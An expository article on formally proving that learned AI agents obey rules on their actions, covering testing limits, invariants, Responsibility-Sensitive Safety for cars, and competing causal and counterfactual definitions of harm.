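# Proving that learned AI agents obey rules on their actions, and why harm is hard to state as a utility threshold

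## What it means to prove that a learned agent obeys a rule

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves statements about everything a system can do, whereas testing shows only what it did on particular occasions. It developed around safety-critical software, which people wrote line by line. A learned agent, such as a neural network that steers a robot or a language model that runs programs and sends messages, instead acquires its way of choosing actions through training. Proving that such an agent obeys a rule means showing mathematically that it never breaks the rule in any course of events allowed by a stated description of the world.

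### Agents, states and traces

Suppose an agent pays a household's bills, one payment at a time. The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. Here, the payment is either unconfirmed by the customer, confirmed, or paid. The agent's possible *actions* are to ask for confirmation, send the payment, or wait. Its *policy* is the function, often a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action. A *trace* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. One harmless trace is "unconfirmed, ask, unconfirmed, ask, confirmed, send, paid". The trace "unconfirmed, send, paid" breaks the rule that the agent must not send a payment before the customer confirms it.

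The usual model of an agent and its environment is the *Markov decision process*, which Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) write as ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩ in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. S and A are the sets of states and actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R gives the reward, which the agent is trained to maximize, and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that still matters. If the customer confirmed a payment of £40 and the agent is about to send £400, a state that records only whether the customer confirmed is missing the amount needed to detect the error.

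Suppose that when the bill-payer asks the customer, it gets a confirmation with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing changes, and that sending always works. Its policy is to ask until the customer confirms and then send. The harmless trace above, with its one unanswered question, has probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A proof that something *never* happens depends on which steps are possible, not on how likely they are. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler model for this purpose, the transition system, which consists of states, actions, the possible steps between states, the starting states, and labels that record which basic facts hold in each state.

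### Why testing cannot cover every case

With three states, a tester could try them all. Running every input of a function that has finitely many proves it correct, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. This is an exception to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. But a bill-payer built on a language model reads invoices and emails, including any text a fraudster has put in them, and nobody can test every possible input. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that testing every pair of query and output is impossible.

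A clean test record can support a claim about how often an agent fails, but the number of trials needed grows quickly as the failure rate falls. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that if an agent fails in 1% of cases, a tester needs 299 independent trials to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. (0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times is just under 0.05.) For a failure rate of one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials. Kaur still considers a clean result on a few hundred prompts strong evidence against common failures, but rare failures are much harder to rule out. Suppose a tester is comparing two possible failure rates, one twice the other. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure cannot halve its odds relative to the lower rate.

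Agents add a further difficulty because they get many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies a test in which the developer splits a dangerous task into ordered milestones and starts the agent at each one, and the agent fails every time. With four milestones and ten failures at each, the record is still compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with an agent that passes each milestone about 8.8% of the time, and so passes all four in a row about 6 times in 100,000. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this bounds the probability of completing the task below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed, the same record gives that bound for only 10 attempts. Both figures also assume that success rates in deployment, whatever has happened earlier, are no higher than in the prepared test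 states, and the test does not check that.

A failure rate also does not measure how severe the failures are. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability of failures that testing has not yet found, but the bound counts trivial and ruinous failures equally. Even as a rate, a published zero can be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits developers' reports, including one result from repeated runs of a single task and another whose denominator counts tasks with 30 attempts each. A 0% reported without a denominator does not even establish that the count was zero, since the figure may have been rounded.

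### The three parts of a guarantee

A proof can cover cases that nobody has run because it argues about all of them together. For that it needs three things, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024 under the name "guaranteed safe AI" and which Bengio and colleagues restate. The *specification* is the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The *world model* is the mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions. The *verifier* is a procedure that checks whether a policy, or a single proposed action, violates the specification in that model. With π for the policy, M for the world model and φ for the specification, the claim to prove is:

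for every trace τ that π can produce in M, τ satisfies φ.

A weaker version requires only that the probability of a trace violating φ is at most ε, for some small ε chosen beforehand.

Without φ there is nothing to prove. "The bill-payer is safe" is neither true nor false until someone says which traces count as unsafe.

The need for M is easier to miss, because a rule such as "send only if the confirmation flag is set" can be checked by looking at the decision alone. But the rule protects the customer only if the flag tracks what the customer really did, including a change of mind a second before the money moves, and the payment tool is the agent's only way to move money. Those are claims about the environment, and a proof about the flag that leaves them out guarantees nothing about the customer's account.

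Finally, suppose the rule and the model M are written down but there is no verifier. A developer can run the policy in a simulation of M for as long as they like, but this is still testing, and the same arithmetic applies as before.

The result always depends on M, which is hard to get right. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a priority but says that world models sound enough for this remain hard to construct. Researchers disagree about how far the scheme can work for powerful general systems. Bengio and colleagues, who build on it, call it an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the programme.

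### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that returns "don't know" for every question is sound.

In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a small robot reads distances from a laser scanner, and its policy scores three moves (forward, left and right) and takes the highest-scoring one. The rule is that when an obstacle stands directly ahead, forward must never get the top score, even if sensor noise shifts the readings a little. The verifier has to consider every reading within a fixed distance of the nominal one, which is an infinite set. One method is to search for a reading that gives forward the top score. An exact search either finds one, which gives the engineer a concrete failure, or proves that none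 exists, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the policy network.

Another method computes a range for each action's score that is guaranteed to contain the score for every reading in the set. If the range is 0.1 to 0.4 for forward and 0.5 to 0.9 for left, forward can never have the highest score, so the proof is complete. If the range for forward were 0.1 to 0.6 instead, the two ranges would overlap, either because the agent can break the rule or because the ranges are too loose. A verifier that stops there is sound but incomplete. It can often do better by splitting the set of readings into smaller pieces and computing new ranges for each piece.

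The robot question concerns an *open-loop property*, which covers a single decision and ignores its consequences. A *closed-loop property* covers the agent and its environment acting on each other over time. For example, if the bill-payer makes six payments of £100 in one day, every payment respects a cap of £100 per payment, but the £600 total breaches a daily limit of £500. The same problem arises in physical control, where small errors accumulate.

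To prove a closed-loop property of the robot, one must show that it never collides from any starting state in a given set. This requires a model of how the room and the robot respond to each move. Because of this added difficulty, only three of the tools in the table that Marzari and colleagues compiled analyze whole runs, and the rest check single decisions.

### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives two definitions that determine what kind of evidence could refute a rule about whole runs. One defines a *safety property*, which requires that something bad never happens. If a trace violates it, then some finite beginning of that trace has no continuation that would satisfy the property. "No payment without confirmation" is a safety property. The trace "unconfirmed, send" violates it, and a later confirmation cannot undo the violation.

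A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, and any finite history can be continued in a way that satisfies it. "The bill eventually gets paid" is a liveness property. No finite log can refute it, because even a customer who has ignored a thousand questions may answer the next one. (In the model with numbers, ten unanswered questions in a row have a probability of about one in ten million, and endless silence has probability zero but is still a possible trace.) With a deadline added, "the bill gets paid within ten steps" is a safety property, because a log of ten steps can refute it. This version gives the customer more information and is usually harder to prove.

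Many useful rules mix the two, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must keep returning to each of two offices forever, must never enter the conference room while it is in use, and must reach the break room at least once. The conference room clause is a safety property, and the others are liveness properties. A *model checker*, a program that explores every possible execution of a finite model, can check whether all executions satisfy such a rule and return a trace that violates it if they don't. A finite part of that trace is enough to show a safety violation, and an engineer can read it step by step.

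"Safety" in this sense describes the form of a rule, whether or not breaking it would be dangerous. For example, "the screen never turns green" is a safety property. A bill-paying agent that only ever waits satisfies the rule "no payment without confirmation", so a proof that an agent obeys this rule does not show that the agent is useful.

### Rules about actions and rules about outcomes

"Never send a payment without confirmation" is a rule about actions. Checking it requires the current state and the proposed action, both of which are available before the payment is sent. Such a rule can support a proof about a run of unlimited length if it maintains an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves.

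"Never make anyone worse off" is a rule about outcomes. It depends on what follows from the action, for everyone whom the action touches. Bengio and colleagues show the extra ingredients in a simple case, where harm depends only on the next state. The probability that action a in state s causes harm is then

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P_harm(s′), summed over all next states s′.

Suppose the agent pays the rent with the tenant's confirmation. There is a 10% chance that an urgent bill arrives the next day and the account can no longer cover it, and half of such cases count as harm, so the probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The payment obeys the rule about confirmation. Checking it against the rule about outcomes requires both numbers before the agent acts. The 10% comes from a model of the tenant's finances, and the half comes from a judgement about what harm is.

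Harm is also hard to express as a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because such a property classifies each trace on its own, and a trace contains only what happened. To judge whether someone is "worse off", somebody has to supply a *baseline*, an alternative course of events to compare with the trace, and competing definitions of harm use different baselines. Wording a rule as a ban on an action does not always avoid this problem. For example, whether an agent obeys "Never send a manipulative message" depends on the message's meaning and its effect on the reader. *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves rules about what an agent does at its interface with other software, leaves truthfulness and non-manipulation outside its scope for this kind of reason.

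Rules about outcomes also need a measure of *utility*, a number that is higher for better outcomes. For a tenant, rent paid on time might have utility 70 and rent paid late utility 60. Utility differs from the reward R of the Markov decision process, which developers choose to shape training. A bill-paying agent rewarded for speed can collect a lot of reward while the tenant's utility falls. Given utilities, "never make anyone worse off" looks like an inequality requiring each person's utility to stay at or above some threshold, but someone must still justify the numbers and the choice of threshold.

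The first step is to write the rule, as far as possible in terms of actions. The second is to decide whether the rule can include harm and, if so, under which definition. The third is to verify whether the agent obeys the rule, first in single decisions and then over whole runs. The fourth is to enforce the rule by blocking each action that would break it when the agent proposes it. The last is to check whether the proof's assumptions hold for the deployed system.

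## Writing a rule about actions that can be proved

A cap on each payment cannot keep the bill-paying agent within its daily limit of £500. An engineer can write a rule that does so in four steps:

1. Choose variables that the agent can observe before it acts. Here they are the proposed amount x and the total p of the payments already made that day.
2. Name the forbidden states, which are those with p > 500.
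3. Find a condition that holds at the start of the day and that every permitted action preserves. Here p ≤ 500 will do.
4. Derive the test that each action must pass, which is p + x ≤ 500.

After five payments of £100, p is 500, and a sixth fails the test.

The condition in step 3 is an inductive invariant. A condition *I* can support a proof of safety if every starting state satisfies it, no forbidden state does, and every state that satisfies it offers at least one action after which *I* is certain to hold again. An action passes the test if every state it can lead to satisfies *I*. An agent that takes only passing actions stays in states that satisfy *I*, however many steps it takes. The requirement that every action pass the test is an *action invariant*. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent picks its actions, so it covers a neural network as well as a hand-written script, provided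 that something makes the agent obey the test.

Computer scientists call this test the *weakest precondition* of I, the least demanding requirement on the present state that guarantees I after the action. *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (Anderson, 2023) uses weakest preconditions to restrict what an agent tries while it is still learning how its environment behaves. Because the tests use a learned model, they ensure safety only with high probability.

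### A vehicle and a wall

With the daily limit, the condition to preserve is just that the current state is not forbidden. That condition is not enough when the state keeps changing whatever the agent does. Suppose a vehicle is a distance d from a wall and heading straight for it at v = 10 m/s. It can brake at b = 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and it chooses a new action every T = 0.5 s.

The obvious candidate, "d is positive", fails because it can hold when a crash is already unavoidable. Braking to a halt takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the vehicle needs v²/2b = 100/10 = 10 m to stop. If it starts braking fully at d = 5 m, then after half a second it has travelled 4.375 m (5 m at constant speed, less ½ × 5 × 0.5² = 0.625 m) and slowed to 7.5 m/s. It is now 0.625 m from the wall and d is still positive, but no available action can prevent a crash. The mistake happened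 earlier, and the condition did not rule it out.

The condition v²/2b ≤ d means that the vehicle can still stop in the space it has. Full braking always preserves it, because d and v²/2b then shrink at the same rate. After half a second of braking from 10 m/s, the vehicle has used 4.375 m and needs another 5.625 m, which again makes 10 m. (At exact equality the vehicle stops touching the wall. An engineer who counts that as a crash can use < instead, and the rest of the argument is the same.)

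For the test, suppose the vehicle holds an acceleration u for one period, with u negative for braking. It travels vT + ½uT² and ends the period at speed v + uT. If it has not already stopped, it needs a further (v + uT)²/2b to do so. The action passes if

vT + ½uT² + (v + uT)²/2b ≤ d.

| Action | Travel in the period | Stopping distance afterwards | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake (u = −5) | 4.375 m | 7.5²/10 = 5.625 m | 10 m |
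| Coast (u = 0) | 5 m | 10²/10 = 10 m | 15 m |
| Accelerate (u = 2) | 5.25 m | 11²/10 = 12.1 m | 17.35 m |

At d = 16 m, the test therefore allows coasting but not accelerating. If the vehicle accelerated, it would be 10.75 m from the wall at 11 m/s and would hit the wall at about 3.7 m/s despite full braking. If it coasts, it will be 11 m from the wall and need 10 m to stop. Coasting again before braking would take 15 m, so at that point it has to brake.

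The test checks only the end of each period, but it also covers the moments in between. The margin d − v²/2b never grows while the vehicle moves forward and brakes no harder than b, so if the margin is at least zero at the end of the period, it was at least zero throughout.

### Rules about order and timing

Some rules are about the order of events, such as "no payment before the customer confirms". *Temporal logic* is a notation for such rules. Its most common form, linear temporal logic, adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". The formula □p means that p holds now and at every later step, while ◇p means that p holds now or at some later step. The formula p U q means that p holds at every step until q does, and that q holds at some point. The braking rule is written □(v²/2b ≤ d).

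The payment rule can be written as □(pay ⇒ confirmed), where ⇒ means "implies" and each payment resets the "confirmed" flag, so that every payment needs its own confirmation. The simpler formula "¬pay U confirmed", where ¬ means "not", also requires the customer to confirm eventually, under the definition of "until" that Manganaris and colleagues give. An agent that never pays therefore breaks the rule if the customer never answers. Adding "or □¬pay" fixes this, but one confirmation still allows any number of payments.

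Here the flag replaces the history, and the same method works for other rules about order. Every formula of linear temporal logic translates into an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time. If the engineer adds the automaton's state to the chosen variables, a safety rule about order becomes a list of states that the automaton must not enter, and the four steps apply as before.

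Rules with deadlines need *signal temporal logic*, which attaches time intervals to the operators and thresholds to measured quantities. With time in hours, □(withdrawn ⇒ □[0,24] ¬pay) forbids any payment in the 24 hours after a customer withdraws consent. The logic also measures the margin by which a trace satisfies a formula. If a vehicle coasts from 16 m to 11 m and then brakes fully, it satisfies the braking rule with 1 m to spare.

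### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents a set of driving rules built this way at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. The rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turn five common-sense duties into distances and required responses. These duties include not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where visibility is poor.

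For a car at speed v_r behind another at speed v_f, the safe distance is

v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B, or zero if that is negative.

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a its greatest acceleration, b the minimum braking it must apply after responding, and B the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The first three terms are the same as in the test for accelerating towards the wall, because the rear car may do anything up to full acceleration before it responds. With a stationary front car, ρ = 0.5 s and the numbers from the example, the formula gives the same 17.35 m. If the front car is instead moving at 10 m/s and brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 6.25 m before stopping, which reduces the safe distance to 11.10 m. Once the gap is smaller than the safe distance, the rear car has ρ seconds to start braking at b or harder, and it must keep braking until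 the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each such rule as a condition on present values only, paired with a "proper response" that avoids a collision from any state that satisfies the condition. His version of the proof compares the cars' positions only at the start and at the end, which is enough only if b is smaller than B. For example, if a car at 20 m/s that brakes at b = 8 m/s² follows one at 10 m/s that never brakes harder than B = 2 m/s², both need 25 m to stop, so with no response time the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the gap shrinks by 8.3 m before it grows again, so a car following 5 m behind would crash.

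RSS contains no utility function. A driving policy maximizes a reward that covers such things as comfort and progress, and the RSS constraints limit the commands the policy may issue. RSS does not guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because in the middle of a busy motorway no action can stop the surrounding cars from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that ruling out such situations would mean staying in the parking lot. They prove that if all road users comply with RSS, there are no collisions. A road user who does not make the proper response is *responsible* for the accident that follows.

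*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later gave a stricter proof of the RSS rules for motion along the lane, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restated RSS as obligations and permissions in a formal logic, because the original equations gave no way to derive the rules' logical consequences. The larger gap is coverage, because, as Hasuo points out, engineers have to write and prove a rule for each driving scenario, and the number of scenarios is huge.

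RSS also influenced standards, though less directly than its promoters hoped. Tom's Hardware reported in *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* that an IEEE working group would take RSS as its starting point. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, came out in April 2022 and has a narrower scope. According to the working group's page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that designers of safety models have to consider. B is an assumption of this kind, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had wanted regulation to fix its value. The standard excludes perception errors and states that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The group has since completed an amendment (2846a-2025) and a guide to choosing and validating values for the assumptions (3321-2024).

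### "Do no harm" as conditions to leave alone

RSS had a forerunner that dealt directly with harm. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal, could obey something like Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. They considered giving the planner a utility function but decided against it, partly because an agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan, while an agent with constraints can stop at the first acceptable one.

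Their main device is the constraint dont-disturb(C). If C is true of something in the initial state, it must still be true after every action in the plan. In their example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, under the constraint that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. When the agent considers deleting paper.tex, the planner compares the effect of deletion with the constraint and finds a conflict if no tape copy exists. It can then add a step to archive the file first, or look for another way to free the space. If no safe plan exists, the agent refuses the order. A weaker constraint, restore(C), requires only that C hold again at the end of the plan. For example, the agent may have to recompress files it has opened. The user's goal overrides this weaker constraint if the two conflict.

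This is close to the four-step procedure, with C as the condition to preserve and the comparison with an action's effects as the test. Unlike that procedure, dont-disturb uses the initial state as its reference point. If everyone can already read one of a user's private files when the agent starts, the agent need not protect it. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies any set of these constraints, so they can never contradict one another.

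However, dont-disturb covers only the harmful conditions that somebody thought to write down. Weld and Etzioni also assume that the agent knows the initial state completely, that nothing else changes the world, and that each action's description lists all its effects. They leave harm through inaction as an open problem, because an agent required to prevent it might spend all its time looking for dangers and never do any useful work.

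### Testing the rule itself

A proof can succeed because the rule is bad, so an engineer should test the rule before trying to prove that an agent obeys it.

A rule is *vacuous* if nothing the agent could do would break it. Some published rules are vacuous. Weld and Etzioni give dont-disturb(P ∧ ¬P), "P and not P", as a legal constraint that forbids the agent to change whether P is true. By their own definition it forbids nothing, because a contradiction is never true in the initial state. The effect they describe requires two constraints, dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P). Manganaris and colleagues write their office robot's rule about the conference room as □C_busy ⇒ ¬C. By the usual convention □ applies only to what directly follows it, so the formula means that if the room is busy forever, the robot is not in it at the start. The robot starts in the storage room, so no behaviour can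 violate this. The rule they describe in words should be written with brackets, as □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C).

To test a rule for vacuity, the engineer should write a trace that the rule ought to reject and check that it does. For a rule of the form "whenever p, then q", the engineer should also use the verifier to try to prove that p never happens. If that proof succeeds, the rule never applies.

The opposite fault is a rule that forbids everything useful. In RSS, a larger B is more cautious because it allows for harder braking by the car in front. With the example's other numbers and both cars at 30 m/s, a B of 8 m/s² gives a safe distance of about 55 m. With an infinite B, the front car counts as standing still and the distance grows to about 111 m, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. Rules can also conflict. If RSS required a car to speed up whenever another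 approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at once. The test is to produce a complete run that finishes the task using only permitted actions, and to prove that the agent has a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant.

Sometimes the rule depends on a variable that the agent cannot observe. An engineer can check for this by looking for two situations that give the agent the same observations but in which the rule allows an action in one and forbids it in the other. For example, if the vehicle's distance sensor can be wrong by 1.5 m, a reading of 16 m is compatible with a true distance of 17 m, where coasting is safe, and with 14.5 m, where it is not. The fix is to assume the worst case and require the reading minus 1.5 m to pass the test. The road surface raises the same problem. On a wet road where b is 4 m/s², coasting at 10 m/s needs 17.5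 m, but a test that still uses 5 m/s² would permit it at 16 m. Each fix makes the rule more cautious, so the engineer has to check again that the agent can still do its job.

The hardest fault to find is a route to harm that nobody listed. An agent that empties paper.tex without deleting it satisfies the disk constraint because the file still exists, but the text is gone. Rule writers can look for such routes by describing the bad outcome without the rule's own variables ("the author can no longer read the paper"), then searching for a trace that obeys the rule and ends in that outcome. People who did not write the rule should do some of the searching, and a model checker can help if the model includes the relevant effects. Each trace found points to a missing variable or condition. Finding no such trace proves little, because the search covers only the outcomes people described and the effects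 they modelled.

A designer may also choose a rule that does not prevent a known kind of harm. In one case from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, and the car hits her. Under RSS the car is not responsible, so it can pass a waiting pedestrian at normal speed.

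## Defining harm as utility below a threshold

RSS protects a pedestrian only against cars that drive wrongly. A rule against harming her has to define harm. The simplest definition assigns each outcome a utility u for each person and counts the outcome as harm for that person if u is below a threshold d. An agent would then be safe if nobody's utility ever fell below d.

But people's utility falls for many reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose d is 0.5, and the tenant whose bills the agent pays loses her job, which lowers her utility to 0.3 whatever the agent does. Every action, including waiting, now breaks the rule, so no policy could pass, and we would learn nothing about the agent from the failure.

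Requiring the agent to *cause* the outcome is not enough. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, mention diseases that surgery can relieve only temporarily. If the threshold d is the utility of good health, a successful operation causes an outcome below d, even though the patient would otherwise have died. It would be odd to say that the surgeon harmed the patient, so a definition also needs a condition about what else was possible.

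### The default utility

The definition that Beckers and colleagues propose uses a *causal model*, a set of variables with equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. One of the variables is the outcome. The threshold d is the *default utility*, roughly the level of welfare that the person is entitled to expect. An action x with outcome o harms someone if three conditions hold:

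1. The outcome is below the default: u(o) < d.
2. Taking x rather than some alternative x′ caused o rather than another outcome o′.
3. The person is better off in o′: u(o) < u(o′).

Under the third condition, the surgeon does not count as causing harm. The everyday test for the second condition is whether o would have happened without x. Beckers and colleagues use a broader test, *actual causation*, which Halpern had developed earlier. In this test, one may hold some other variables at their actual values while changing x to x′, and x counts as a cause if o′ then results. The difference matters when a second cause would have produced the same outcome if x had not.

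Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn this into an amount:

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

taking the largest value over all the alternatives that satisfy the causal condition. Harm is thus the shortfall from the default or from the better outcome, whichever is lower. If u(o) = 0.6 and u(o′) = 0.9, the amount depends on d as follows.

| Default d | Lower of d and 0.9 | Harm |
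|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The agent does the same thing with the same result in every row.

Their own example is a restaurant bill of $100 with a customary tip of 20%. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so the default utility is 0.2. If Alice has only $5 and gives all of it, she doesn't harm the waiter, because no better outcome was available. If she gives only $1 of the $5, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, although $30 would be best for the waiter, so minimizing harm is different from maximizing utility.

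In much of Europe, where waiters don't expect a tip, the default would be zero, so Alice could give nothing without harming the waiter. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default d. They regard this as a strength, because people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient by euthanasia can express this as a disagreement about the default.

The list of alternatives matters as much as the default. In another of their cases, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from a stationary vehicle, and its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car swerves into a safety fence and injures him. His utility is 0.5, compared with 0 for hitting the vehicle and 1 for no injury, and the default is 1. The swerve counts as harm because Bob would be unhurt without it if we hold fixed that the car did not hit the vehicle. Driving straight on would also have harmed him,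 so a rule against all harm leaves the car no permitted action.

Beckers and colleagues therefore define *strict harm*, which also requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. The swerve is not strict harm if the only alternative was to drive on. But Bob claims that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes "alert Bob" as a third option, the swerve strictly harms him.

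### Counterfactual harm and the default action

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a default action instead of a default utility. Its first example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to 80% survival, but Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it.

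Their definition compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under the default action ā. If action a in circumstances x led to outcome y, the harm is

Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)), summed over y*.

Here y* ranges over the outcomes that ā might have produced, and the sum includes only those in which the person would have been better off. Benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. If survival has utility 1, death has utility 0 and ā is "no treatment", the expected values are as follows.

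| | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Benefit minus harm is 0.3 in both rows, which is the gain in survival over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality always holds. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To change that, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets the extra weight given to harm.

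Giving a lower reward for deaths after Treatment 2 would not have the same effect if the disease changed. Suppose Treatment 1 became the drug that cures 80% and kills 20%, and Treatment 2 became the one that never kills. The survival rates would be the same as before, so the agent would keep choosing Treatment 1, even after retraining.

The main theorem of Richens and colleagues generalizes this. For any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, some change in how outcomes come about will make the agent's best policy *strictly harmful*, which means that another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The theorem needs only the mild assumption that the person's utility depends to some degree on outcomes and not just on the agent's action. It doesn't show that such a change is likely, but it does show that no objective of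 this kind can substitute for a measure of harm in every environment.

They also applied the definition to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomized trials, with a zero dose as the default. The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the improvement. These results depend on the model's assumption about how the same patient would respond to different doses. A trial that gives each patient one dose cannot test that assumption.

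The two groups have criticized each other's baselines. Beckers and colleagues object that if "no treatment" is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, and would be preferable to one that uses Treatment 2. Whether it would be preferable depends on how the agent uses the measure. An agent that subtracts harm, weighted by λ, from utility scores Treatment 2 at 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment at 0.5, so it still prescribes Treatment 2 for any λ below 3. But a verified rule that expected harm must be zero would forbid Treatment 2 and allow the hospital to treat nobody.

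Beckers and colleagues also describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the harm is zero by definition. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison and may itself be harmful compared with another action. To find out what the drug did to this patient, one should compare it with no treatment. This is a fair answer for someone investigating a case afterwards, but a verifier needs the baseline before anything has happened.

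In the other direction, Richens and colleagues argue that measuring harm against a default utility counts harm where there is none. If the default is being cured, Treatment 1 counts as harming the 16% of patients who die on it but would have lived on Treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8). Doctors would normally call Treatment 1 less effective for those patients, not harmful.

Richens and colleagues also argue that the default utility misses some harm. Suppose Bob has $100, a thief takes $40, and a colleague replaces it. With a default of $100, Bob ends at the default, so the theft doesn't count as harm. To count the full $40, the default has to be at least $140, which is more than Bob ever had.

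### Pre-emption, withheld benefits and people who would not exist

Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the basic version of counterfactual harm is zero, though Alice plainly harmed him. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Actual causation handles it by holding fixed that Eve did not steal the clubs, so Bob would have kept them if Alice had not taken them. Richens and colleagues handle it with a *path-specific* version of their definition, which leaves out the effect of Alice's action on Eve.

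The modeller must then decide which paths to leave out. Richens and colleagues give two stories with identical equations. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob and thereby prevents a better thief from taking $2. In the other, Alice shoots a prisoner, who dies painlessly, because his captor is about to torture him to death. Richens and colleagues leave out a path in the first story and keep it in the second, so the theft counts as harm and the shooting does not. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets a modeller tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that the choice of paths is part of the question being asked. But a program that has only the equations and the utilities cannot distinguish the two stories.

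Actual causation has its own counterexample. A soldier is drowning, and an officer on the bank does not swim out. One enemy sniper shoots only if the officer attempts a rescue, and another shoots only if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as a cause of the death and as harm, although he could not have saved the soldier. It also counts as harm under the strict version, because the alternative was no worse than what happened. This counterexample seems to me more serious than the objection about Treatment 1, because no choice of default fixes it as long as the second sniper's shot is to count as harm.

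A simpler difficulty is that whether withholding a benefit counts as harm depends on the baseline. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman has only failed to benefit him. Under both definitions, this is not harm if the baseline is that Robin has no clubs. If Robin is Batman's long-serving caddy and gets new clubs every season, the baseline is that he receives them, and withholding them is harm.

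Richens and colleagues extend the case to challenge the default utility. Alice, who owes Bob nothing, does not give him a golf club, and Eve robs him because he has nothing to defend himself with. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default must be higher than the utility of being robbed. But then Alice also harmed Bob, since he ended below the default and a gift from her would have prevented the robbery. A default action avoids this problem because it can be chosen separately for Alice and for Eve. Beckers and colleagues allow the default utility to vary with the context, but Alice and Eve act in the same context.

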